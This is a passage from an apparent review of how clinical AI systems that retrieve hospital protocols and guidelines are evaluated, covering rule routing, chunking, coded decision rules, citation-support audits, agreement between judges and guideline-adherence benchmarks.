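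Retrieval may work better in a hospital than in these tests. A few hundred short rules are a much smaller and cleaner collection than the mix of medical texts and Wikipedia that the researchers searched. They also point out that benchmarks rarely include institution-specific protocols, where retrieval has the most to offer because the model can't already know the answer. But a hospital's rules may closely resemble each other, as K-07 and K-11 do, which makes the search harder.

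### Routing errors and the citation rate

The same experiment shows that a citation rate is a poor measure of retrieval. At least 185 of GPT-4o's 200 responses (92.5%) contained a reference, about the same as the citation rates reported for TRACE. But the search had found nothing relevant for 62 of the questions. At most 15 responses lacked a reference, so GPT-4o must have given references for at least 47 of those questions without having received a relevant passage. Some of these references may have come from the model's memory, as 11.1% of its references did overall. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant.

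The same can happen with hospital rules. If the router passes K-07 instead of K-11 for the patient with an eGFR of 18, a model that cites whatever it receives will cite K-07, and the citation rate stays the same. The rate would fall only if the model left K-07 uncited because it did not apply, which is what a hospital should want. To catch the error, someone has to work out from the full protocol which rules apply to the patient and compare them with the activated rules.

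### Rules that the router misses

How often a router misses a rule depends on how much is known about the patient. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested this with *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. They gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash a patient description and the titles of 354 articles, from which it could choose up to five. In cases about treatment, where the condition was usually known or suspected, its choices included the right article 97.3% of the time. This fell to 56.1% in cases about diagnosis, because the symptoms could fit many conditions.

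If a protocol is filed under a diagnosis, such as sepsis, a router can't choose it by title until a clinician or a program has flagged that diagnosis as possible. Triggers written as findings, such as a lactate above 4, partly avoid this problem but cause false alarms, for example when a patient's lactate is high because of a long seizure.

There seems to be no published figure for how often a router misses a hospital's own rule when the rule applies to the patient. Some developers acknowledge the risk. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) says that routing in its eye-care system sometimes adds unnecessary searches or omits required evidence. Later filtering can also discard partly relevant passages, leaving replies concise but incomplete.

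### Too much text, or too little

A system can pass the model more rules to make it more likely that the right one is included. When Bergamaschi and colleagues raised the limit from one article to nine, the right article turned up more often, but precision, roughly the share of the supplied text that was the right article, fell from 58.3% to 19.2%. Counting clinically acceptable alternatives, 83.1% of plans agreed with the guideline when the model received no article and 87.0% when it received one, and agreement hardly improved beyond three. A Gemini model wrote the cases from the articles and another graded the plans, though the second model's grades matched physicians' ratings in 89% of a sample of 200.

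Agreement was lower when the model received the full text of the correct article (92.4%) than when it received only the relevant section (96.2%). One patient had back pain with weakness in the foot, for which the guideline calls for an immediate MRI scan. Given the relevant section, the model ordered the scan in most runs. Given the whole article, it usually put the scan off because it applied the advice for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks.

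Shorter extracts, by contrast, can leave out something the patient needs. In a case of Crohn's disease with a draining fistula, the model received only the section on investigations. It ordered every required test but missed the antibiotics, which were in the treatment section.

A hospital can lose exceptions in the same way. If the potassium protocol opens with a paragraph that excludes patients with poor kidney function and gives the doses two pages later, a program that splits the document by paragraph may store the dose without the exclusion. No study seems to have measured how often this happens. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a trade-off in which large pieces dilute the recommendation with other text, while very small ones lose necessary context. The paper's finer index stores each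 recommendation separately, with its strength and level of evidence attached. A rule such as K-07 likewise keeps its trigger and action in one unit, which preserves the exceptions as long as whoever writes the rule puts them in the trigger.

### Tables and flowcharts

Much of a protocol's content is in tables and flowcharts, which standard software handles badly. If a program cuts a page into pieces of 500 characters, a dose can be separated from the column heading that gives it meaning. To prevent this, Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, stored each table row separately with its headings attached, and tested the method on 26 guidelines in English and Chinese. For questions about tables, the right element was among the top five results 74.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% when they stored each page element without its context.

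The search did much worse on flowcharts, finding the right element for only 2 of 15 questions. But Lin and Du had converted the flowcharts of just one English guideline into searchable steps, so this result mainly shows how the search performs on unconverted flowcharts. Another failure involved a question comparing drug options for two kinds of lung cancer. The answer was split across two branches of a treatment algorithm, and no single stored unit covered both.

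Across all 199 questions, the method put the right page in the top five results 87.9% of the time but the right element only 54.3% of the time. A test that checks only page numbers would make retrieval look much better than it is. The experiment tested only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often these misses would have led a model to a wrong answer.

An older study shows how much a guideline's format alone can affect a model's accuracy. Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 Turbo 20 questions about hepatitis C, five times each. It answered 43% correctly without the guideline and 67% with the raw text of the PDF. Accuracy rose to 78% after they removed page headers and the bibliography and converted the tables to data files, to 90% after they also made the layout consistent and rewrote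 the tables as lists, and to 99% after adding instructions on how to read that layout. On the five questions about tables, rewriting the tables as lists raised accuracy from 60% to 96%.

Kresevic and colleagues put the whole guideline in the prompt, so they tested the effect of formatting, not whether a search finds the right passage. Their model dates from 2023, and newer ones probably read tables better. Rewriting a table as text is still a low-effort precaution for a hospital, since it has to be done only once per version of the guideline.

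### Code as the router: MedDEx

In MedDEx, a system by Lu and colleagues, a language model extracts facts about the patient, and code uses them to select the treatment pathway. For lung cancer, these facts include tumour size, affected lymph nodes, previous surgery and mutations. The code works out the cancer's stage and checks nine treatment scenarios in a fixed order until one fits. The model then writes the plan from the guideline text for that scenario.

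In one case, surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two lymph nodes near the lung contained cancer. The model extracted these facts, and the code computed the correct stage and selected post-surgical treatment. Like the patient's clinician, the model then recommended at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation. A competing system missed the cancerous lymph node and got the stage wrong, but still recommended the right drug.

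Lu and colleagues also compared code with a language model on the selection step alone, giving both the same extracted facts and the correct stage. The table shows how often each chose the same scenario as the patient's clinician.

| What selected the scenario | All cases | Not metastatic | Metastatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Model, with the entry rules added | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
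| Model, with entry rules and step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Code | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

Most of the gap comes from metastatic cancer, where the right scenario depends on a combination of mutation status, number of lesions and earlier treatment. For other patients, code was only about four points better. With step-by-step reasoning, the model found the right broad group of scenarios as often as code did, in 94.2% of cases, but it often picked the wrong scenario within the group. This is the same problem as with K-07 and K-11, except that a language model makes the choice instead of a similarity search. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt reduced exact agreement to 35.4%.

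The 79.9% is how often the code matched the scenario that a keyword program inferred from the clinician's written plan, so it isn't quite an accuracy rate. No independent panel checked whether the clinicians had followed the guideline, and in some of the remaining 20% the code may have been right and the clinician may not have followed it.

In this test, selecting a scenario also improved the plans, even when the selection was imperfect. When the researchers gave the model the guideline text for all nine scenarios instead of the selected one, treatment agreement fell by 15.7 points, from 65.5 to 49.8. Letting the model choose the scenario lowered agreement by only 4.7 points.

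Retrieval did badly in the same experiments. On MedGUIDE, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions built from clinical decision trees, Qwen3-8B scored 68.77% when prompted directly and 51.68% when given retrieved guideline passages. Llama-3.1-8B also dropped, from 66.65% to 54.78%. The reason is unclear, because the paper states that all methods had the same guideline knowledge but also describes the directly prompted model as receiving only the task prompt. That model may have done better because it had the whole guideline, or because it had no guideline text to distract it.

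MedDEx scored 69.70% on MedGUIDE with Qwen3-8B, less than a percentage point above the single model. Its advantage was much larger on MEGA-CDP, where systems must follow a given guideline to a conclusion. It scored 96.29% there, compared with 83.17% for the single model and 76.00% with retrieval. However, the researchers compiled the rules for both benchmarks from the same decision trees that define the correct answers. They used no test answers, but the code would always reach the right conclusion if the model extracted the facts correctly. The same would be true for a hospital that coded its own protocols without mistakes.

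All the models in these experiments have 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which Lu and colleagues didn't test. Those models might close much of the gap in selecting scenarios, but code would still have some advantages. A reviewer can see which condition led to the code's choice, and the approach needs few model calls. MedDEx needed two per MedGUIDE question, while a system in which several copies of the model discuss the case needed about 21.

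### When the record is incomplete or misread

The accuracy of coded rules depends on the facts they receive. With the same rules throughout, the MedDEx code agreed with the clinician's scenario in 79.9% of cases when given the correct stage, 67.0% when the system had to work out the stage itself, and 24.7% when the code had to rely on a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. The exact stage was correct in only 18.2% to 31.9% of cases, depending on the model and language. Staging errors affected the plans less than these figures suggest, because patients with different stages often belong in the same scenario.

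Information can also be missing altogether. The opinion piece *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that discussions of clinical AI pay too much attention to invented facts and too little to patient data that a system fails to retrieve. This point matters particularly for triggers. If nobody has measured the patient's eGFR, the trigger of K-07 is neither true nor false. The router can leave the rule out, activate it anyway, or report that it needs an eGFR. Reporting the gap is clearly the safest option for potassium, but the system can do so only if it can represent "unknown".

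MedDEx only partly accounts for missing information. Its model can return "unknown" for a few items, such as mutation status, but the published results come from a version that fills in defaults for missing values. The last lung cancer rule classes a tumour as resectable if there is no distant spread and none of the earlier conditions fits. A patient whose lymph node results are missing from the record could therefore be placed on the pathway for surgery. Lu and colleagues did not test a version that declines to choose a pathway when information is missing.

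The Large Language Expert of Al-Dajani and colleagues allows "unknown" as an answer to every question about a patient. Its developers tested whether it could list the tests each patient still needed before treatment, using the records of 100 patients with breast or colon cancer from the University of California, San Francisco. The system processed each patient twice, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with everything up to the start of treatment, and a primary care physician employed by the company corrected the output. The physician changed 2.1% of 12,532 extracted answers. The developers attributed 1.3% to real errors by the system and the rest to quirks of the study data or the physician's mistakes.

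The system got 1.3% of answers wrong, and each review involved about 63 answers, so there was an average of roughly 0.8 errors per review. Some errors were basic, such as taking a 56-year-old patient to be over 65. Dates accounted for 36.6% of the corrected answers. The system also recorded a woman as postmenopausal because she was over 50, when her menopausal status wasn't in the record and it should have answered "unknown", which it was allowed to do.

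In the second step, the physician changed 4.5% of 2,971 recommended tests. Many of these changes were matters of clinical judgement, where the system had applied the guideline but the physician disagreed with the result for that patient. The physician finished a typical case in less than 7.5 minutes, but was checking the system's answers instead of reading each record independently, and may have missed errors that looked plausible. Al-Dajani and colleagues conclude that the system is not accurate enough to work without review.

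### Outdated and conflicting rules

A router can retrieve an outdated version of the right rule. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this risk with 630 cases in which the correct answer depended on a recent change to US guidance. Without any guideline text, seven Gemini models followed the new guidance 70.9% of the time on average. Supplying the new edition raised this by 15 points, while supplying the old one pushed every model well below its score with no text, so storing an outdated rule can be worse than storing none. Supplying the US edition also lowered scores on cases set in other countries, and a router that returns a sister hospital's protocol would probably cause a similar drop.

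Old guideline versions also complicate testing. Masimov and colleagues examined 606 statements that an automatic checker had flagged as contradicting European heart guidelines, and attributed 37 of them to a mismatch between guideline versions.

The Large Language Expert stores each guideline as a separate rule set with a name and version number. When a guideline changes, experts edit the affected rules and save a new version, and the hospital decides when to switch. Hospitals often need time to train staff before a change, so the newest version isn't always the right one to run. The hospital's own rules take priority over national ones, and in the developers' example, a professional society's guidelines rank between the two.

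Priority determines which rule applies, but it can also remove instructions that nobody at the hospital decided to drop. Suppose a national rule says to replace potassium and check magnesium, and K-07 overrides it. The patient gets the hospital's dose, but the magnesium check disappears because K-07 doesn't mention it. Al-Dajani and colleagues suggest keeping rule sets narrow to limit this risk and leave automatic detection to future versions. They counted the physician's corrections in their evaluation but reported no separate test of stacking, so it is unclear how often such losses would occur.

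In some conflicts, neither guideline takes precedence. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a question-answering system for chronic fatigue syndrome whose developers recorded four substantive conflicts between current guidelines. The most serious is between German and British health bodies over cognitive behavioural therapy. The system ranks passages about these conflicts higher if the user asks about conflicts and lower otherwise. This keeps answers simple, but a clinician who hasn't heard of the dispute has no reason to ask. Showing the conflict, as the Large Language Expert can, seems better when the options differ in risk, though no published test appears to have compared the two approaches.

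### The work of maintaining coded rules

Hospitals have to write these rules and keep them up to date. *Using Large Language Models to Retrieve Critical Data from Clinical Processes* (2024) estimates that a short care pathway at the Mayo Clinic takes up to two weeks to produce, and a complex one up to seven months, or about 100 hours of continuous work. Much of that time goes to gathering experts and reaching agreement, which a hospital has to do whether or not it turns the result into code. In the same study, Llama 2, an early open-weight model, drafted a diabetes pathway in a few minutes, and the researchers judged it accurate. Such drafts could make the writing much faster, though experts would still have to agree on the content.

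Converting guidelines into coded rules is already largely automatic. For MedDEx, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules, and the researchers tested them and compared them with the guidelines. The researchers note that these checks are not independent clinical validation. Al-Dajani and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to translate guidelines into formal logic, which makes contradictions and gaps easier to find, and experts reviewed the result.

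Mistakes still get through. Of the valid corrections to extracted answers in the San Francisco study, 23.0% came from questions that the developers had not made specific enough. One asked whether the patient had "advanced disease (stage III)", and the model could reasonably answer yes for a patient with stage IV. A mistake like this recurs for every patient it applies to until someone notices. If a programmer typed 13 instead of 30 as the eGFR limit in K-07, the code would activate the rule for every patient with an eGFR of 18, and the model would have a rule to cite each time.

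## Audits of cited text: whether the source supports the recommendation

A mistyped limit in K-07 changes which patients the rule applies to but not what it prescribes, so a reviewer can still compare the recommendation with the text it cites. Researchers have made this comparison for thousands of medical answers, mostly using public guidelines and journal articles as sources. Many developers only check that the citations look right, which is much easier.

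### Checks of form

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of US health systems and technology companies, hosts *Clinical CDS Citation Accuracy Evaluation* (Kejriwal, 2025), an example notebook (a document with runnable code) for measuring "citation accuracy". The notebook calculates the share of responses with at least one citation and the share of web links that lead to approved domains, such as those of the US National Institutes of Health and major journals. The suggested pass marks are 95% and 90%, respectively.

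The notebook runs on five made-up answers. The code catches one with no citation and another that cites only two unapproved websites. Such checks are worth having because they use almost no computing resources and can run on every answer.

The code in Kejriwal's notebook never opens a link, so an answer about potassium could cite a government page about asthma and pass. Journal and PubMed identifiers pass on format alone. The search pattern doesn't require the label "PMID", so any separate number of seven or eight digits counts as a PubMed citation, including a patient's record number or a date written as 20251008. Kejriwal presents the notebook as a demonstration to build on, and suggests adding a check that links work and a comparison of the answer's wording with a reference passage. Comparing wording is also a weak test, because a wrong dose can differ from the right one by a single digit,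 as "20 mmol" and "40 mmol" do.

The TRACE citation rate is the same kind of check, applied to rule identifiers instead of links.

Real sources often don't fully support the claims they are cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 3,342 citations from the model DeepSeek-V4, all with identifiers that existed. A language model that read each paper's title and abstract rated 41.2% as supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it and 13.1% as not supporting it. A second model rated 7.6% as not supporting the claim. Some of the missing support may have been in the full papers, which neither model read.

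### How an audit of support works

Auditors split an answer into statements, pair each one with the passages it cites, and have a judge decide whether the passages support it. The judge can be a clinician, which is slow and expensive. It can also be an entailment classifier, a fairly small model trained to label a passage as implying a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. Recent audits mostly use a prompted large language model instead.

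Two scores summarise the result. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, define them with a judge J that returns 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none:

*Citation recall: the share of statements s for which J(s, all passages cited for s) = 1.*

*Citation precision: the share of citations c for which J(s, c) is above 0, where s is the statement that cites c.*

Recall therefore counts statements, while precision counts citations. Take an invented answer about a patient with a potassium of 3.2 and healthy kidneys:

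> Give potassium chloride 20 mmol by mouth once [K-07]. Measure potassium and magnesium after 4 hours [K-07] [K-11]. Low potassium can disturb the heart rhythm.

K-07 fully supports the dose. It doesn't mention magnesium, so it supports only part of the next sentence, and K-11, the rule for patients with failing kidneys, supports none of it. The sentence about heart rhythm is true but has no citation. One of the three statements has full support, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support at least part of their statement, so precision is 67%. The citation rate counts the same answer as adherent.

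If the auditors accepted partial support, recall would double to 67%. Published figures vary a lot with how much support auditors require. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked 200 claims about rare diseases against the abstracts they cited. Of these claims, 99% were consistent with the abstract, but only 53% were directly implied by it.

### SourceCheckup

The best-known medical audit is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues published in 2025. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a Stanford HAI article by members of the team about the preprint, describes the design. The team's software generated 1,200 questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five models answered with sources, and GPT-4 judged whether the source supported the statement in more than 40,000 pairs.

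GPT-4 with web search did best, but up to 30% of its statements were not supported by its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. As few as 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. The four models without search also gave many links that didn't work.

A statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence did not count against the answer. This test is more lenient than the definition of recall above, and too lenient for a ward, where a doctor will probably open only the source cited next to the dose.

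Based on the two figures for GPT-4, the unsupported statements also seem to be concentrated in some of the answers. If each answer had five statements and 30% of statements failed independently, only about 17% of answers would be fully supported (0.7 to the fifth power), but about half were. Some answers can therefore be mostly unsupported even when the average over all statements is much better.

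Some of the errors would be easy to miss. One model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but the source it cited covered only biphasic machines, which use less energy. Support was worst for the questions from Reddit, where the cited sources fully supported only 30% of the answers from GPT-4 with search.

The published version covered seven models and found that 50% to 90% of their answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported. All of these models are old now, and they had to find their own sources, whereas a hospital system supplies the protocols.

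### Exact quotations with missing details

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent audit and closer to the hospital case. It gave 14 models the same retrieved sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model answered 222 questions and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Code checked whether the quotation was in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

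| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation supports at least part | Quotation supports everything | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

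Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted a guideline, but most of its claims added something that wasn't in the quotation. In one answer it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy and quoted a sentence that recommends the aspirin but doesn't give the starting week. Additions like this made up 347 of the 401 cases where the quotation didn't fully support the claim. In another 40, the model made a recommendation stronger than its source, such as by changing "should" to "must". Claude Opus 5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. It also wrote more long sentences, which contain more for a quotation to support.

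When Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the sections for the missing evidence, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the details were in the text that the tested model had received, but it had quoted too little. That is a much smaller fault than inventing details, although a doctor in a hurry sees a detail without a source in either case. A prompt that required quotations to cover every point improved most models' scores but did not close the gap.

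A short rule such as K-07 avoids part of this problem, because the screen can show the whole rule and the model doesn't have to choose an extract. The magnesium check in the invented answer would still be unsupported. Real questions may be harder than the test questions, since the researchers generated each one from a guideline section that contained the answer.

### Two German guideline studies

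Most studies of retrieval in health care don't check whether the retrieved text supports the answer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 of these studies. Only 41 evaluated whether answers were faithful to the retrieved text, and 22 checked the evidence in fine detail.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked language models 50 questions about the national guideline on oral cancer. A version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline cited it in 89.3% of its answers, while systems without access did so in 6.0% to 25.3%. An answer counted as citing the guideline if it named the guideline, a chapter, a recommendation number or an evidence level, so these figures show how often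 answers included a citation, not whether the guideline supported them.

They then ran five models with and without retrieval and reported that retrieval raised "citation groundedness" from 0% to between 51% and 89%. The measure comes from the retrieval logs, and the paper notes that a model without retrieval must score zero because it can't cite a location in text it never received. Groundedness therefore seems to measure whether the cited location was in the retrieved text. This helps detect invented references but doesn't test whether the passage supports the answer. Groundedness also had little to do with accuracy. With retrieval, GPT-5 had 89% groundedness and Qwen3 had 51%, but their accuracy scores were 4.48 and 4.38 out of 5.

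The other study did not score citations. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) asked language models 85 questions about guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries, and two specialists rated the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6% of its answers correct and 10.6% wrong. GPT-4o mini got 57.6% right with retrieval and 20.0% without it.

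In the error analysis, 40 of the 50 wrong answers from the four models with retrieval came from retrieval problems, such as confusing passages about surgery on the artery with passages about stents. An audit of support could miss these errors, because a model that accurately repeats the stent passage and cites it will pass even if the question was about surgery.

### How far the judges agree

Auditors usually test an automatic judge by comparing its labels with those of people. Raw agreement can mislead when most statements get the same label, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

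*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Two reviewers who each accept 90% of statements at random will agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

Wang, Tan and colleagues compared several judges with doctors. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 cited claims that GPT-5.5 had already judged. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two authors provided the human labels for 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts.

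| Study | Automatic judge | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Tan and colleagues, recall | SciFive-MedNLI, a medical entailment classifier | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Wang, Tan and colleagues, recall | GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Wang, Tan and colleagues, recall | Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| *MedAgent-R1* | GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.81 and 0.86 | 0.85 |

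The newer judge models match human ratings almost as closely as people match each other's. The studies used different claims and labels, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Doctors agreed less (0.66) on whether a single citation gave at least partial support, which is the judgement used to calculate citation precision.

GPT-5.5 and the physicians disagreed mostly about small inferences. For example, one source advised against a drug when the eGFR is below 30, and the claim citing it was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A hospital might prefer GPT-5.5's stricter judgment, because a drug can be safe at an eGFR of 72 and still need a lower dose at 50.

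In the results reported for SourceCheckup, GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This is encouraging but partly expected, because a consensus removes some individual physicians' mistakes and is easier to match than a single physician's judgment.

A model judge's reliability also depends on the material. In *MedRAGChecker* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged the same claims against the same evidence and gave the same label 96.2% of the time on PubMedQA, a set of questions based on research abstracts, but only 32.1% on MedRedQA, which comes from Reddit. A judge validated on journal abstracts therefore needs a new test before a hospital uses it on terse local rules. High agreement between two models, such as the kappa of 0.88 in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cannot replace a comparison with clinicians, because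 both models may make the same mistakes.

Human raters can also share a bias. The three surgeons who rated the oral cancer answers agreed almost perfectly, but they could also tell which answers came from a model given the guideline 98.5% of the time, even after software had removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the surgeons' expectations may have influenced their scores, and that the automatic judge may have had the same bias.

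Agreement is much lower when physicians rate verifiability as a general impression than when the question is whether a particular passage supports a particular statement. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.09 for verifiability and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other qualities, including accuracy. About two-thirds of the physicians were assigned to see the answers without their citations, which may partly explain the low agreement on verifiability.

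### Supported recommendations that are still wrong

A judge that assessed support perfectly would still approve some dangerous advice. For example, a recommendation of 20 mmol for the patient with failing kidneys scores 100% on both recall and precision if it cites K-07. The judge in the study by Zhang and colleagues received only the question, the claim and the quotations. A judge with similar inputs could detect this error only if the question included the patient's eGFR, the quotation included the rule's trigger, and it was instructed to compare them.

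*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes answers that present evidence about one drug as if it concerned another. Automatic checks for invented facts and unfaithful citations don't detect this error, because every citation is real and the text matches its source closely.

Another rule may contradict the cited one, as K-11 does for the patient with failing kidneys. *eTracer* (2026) found that 30 readers noticed 27.9% of contradictions when they had only a reference to the whole document, and 23.4% when they saw the supporting passages. They noticed 51.9% when the display also marked contradicting passages. An audit that looks only for support can likewise miss contradictions.

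Leaving out a required step can raise the score. If the invented answer had stopped after its first sentence, without the recheck, recall would have risen from 33% to 100%. A developer who optimises for support may therefore end up with a system that omits required steps. Some unsupported statements are also good advice. Many doctors would want the magnesium check, for example.

Support from a cited source also does not show where the recommendation came from. Wang, Tan and colleagues compared GPT-4o citing retrieved papers while it answered with GPT-4o answering from its own knowledge and adding citations afterwards. On PubMedQA, the answers from its own knowledge were less accurate (50.6% against 75.6%) but had much higher citation recall (75.9% against 51.3%). Because the second method searched for papers that matched each finished sentence, it could find support for wrong answers as well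 as right ones.

The paper's method keeps the citations written with the answer and adds more from a second search. On BioASQ, another set of biomedical questions, this raised GPT-4o's citation recall from 53.9% to 84.9%. Accuracy and text scores stayed the same, so presumably only the citations changed. A hospital's developers could raise their citation recall in the same way without changing any recommendations.

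## Benchmarks that compare the decision with the guideline

To score a model's recommendation alone, researchers work out what the guideline prescribes for a particular patient and check whether the model recommends the same thing. Adding citations afterwards can't raise this score.

This is a test of agreement. The simplest score is a share of cases:

*Accuracy: the share of cases in which y matches g(x).*

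As before, y is the model's recommendation and x is the patient's findings. The reference answer, g(x), is meant to be what the guideline prescribes for that patient. Researchers get it from experts, decision trees, code or hospital records, and the choice of source affects the model's score.

### Where the reference answer comes from

Experts can judge messy, realistic cases, but they don't always agree. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a benchmark of cancer treatment decisions, one oncologist agreed with the reference label in all 50 cases reviewed and another in only 34. Of the 16 disagreements, 15 were about whether the record contained enough information or which treatment was best. The score of a benchmark that relies on a single expert partly measures how closely the model's answers match that expert's preferences.

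Decision trees avoid this problem because each branch ends in one answer. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the MEGA-CDP benchmark from such trees. They used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 guidelines into trees and to write a patient case for each of the 42,353 branches. These cases are more clear-cut than real ones because each contains the facts needed to reach a single answer.

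Code can give a wrong answer consistently. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converted guideline recommendations into 2,793 small programs and used them to train a model. Rerunning the programs reproduced every stored answer. The paper also compared one program with its source, a guideline on collecting urine from children. The guideline calls for a catheter if staff can't reliably catch a clean sample, but the program could recommend both methods at once. Correcting this would change a reference answer in four of the six training examples in which a patient fact changes.

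Hospital records describe real patients, but the doctors' orders in them may breach the protocol. Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with clinicians' decisions for lung cancer and with guideline trees elsewhere, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

### Recognising a recommendation and making one

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested whether models that recognise a recommendation also make it when a patient needs it. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each one, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a simulated doctor gives a patient that advice. The researchers used each conversation in two tests, where r is the recommendation:

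*Detection: the model reads the whole conversation and lists the recommendations in it, and the list includes r.*

*Adherence: the model reads the conversation up to the point where the doctor would give r, and its own reply includes r.*

The tested models received no guideline text, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In the detection test, the models also had to name the guideline the recommendation came from.

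| Model | Detection | Correct guideline title | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.47% | 29.68% | 63.18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.62% | 13.24% | 50.01% |
| GPT-4o | 82.65% | 7.91% | 41.75% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.38% | 5.33% | 21.77% |

Detection doesn't require much knowledge of guidelines, although Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing and doing. If the simulated doctor says to take 20 mmol of potassium and have another blood test in four hours, a model can list that advice without having seen K-07. To give the advice itself, the model would have to identify the potassium of 3.2, recall the rule, check that the patient has working kidneys and can swallow, and decide that it is time to act. Llama3-8B detected recommendations about as often as GPT-5 but made them only a third as often.

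The gap between detecting recommendations and making them was wider for 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-4o detected 89.56% of these and made 39.37%.

The adherence scores are probably too low. Each conversation has one target recommendation, so a reply that gives other sound advice or first asks a sensible question can score zero. The judge also had to score each reply 0 or 1, with no option for partial credit. When clinicians and medical students scored a sample of replies, they rated about 44% as partial matches and fewer than one in five as complete misses. The judge counted more than half of the partial matches as failures. The reported agreement between the judge and the human raters (a kappa of 0.70) excludes the partial matches.

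Models also make mistakes when they are given the guideline. Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the guideline text along with each of 7,458 cases. When the case description included all the necessary facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision 75.38% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 63.06% of the time. When the models had to get the facts by asking a simulated patient one question at a time, these figures fell to 45.40% and 23.73%. Part of GPT-5.4's drop may be due to formatting, because it completed only 74.77% of the conversations in the required form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.22%, so formatting explains very little of its drop.

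Chen and colleagues also compared each model's steps with the guideline's and averaged the mismatch. With all the facts supplied, GPT-5.4 followed the guideline's steps most closely, although several models made more correct decisions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision after skipping some steps and reversing the order of others. Some deviations are harmless, since it rarely matters whether a doctor asks about allergies before or after kidney disease. But a model that skips the kidney question and happens to recommend the right dose may recommend the wrong one for the next patient.

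### Changing one fact about the patient

A model can do well on fixed cases by repeating familiar warnings. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 467 multiple-choice questions from sources such as the Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that can be risky for older people. In 183 of the questions, the researchers changed a fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, so that a safety rule started or stopped applying.

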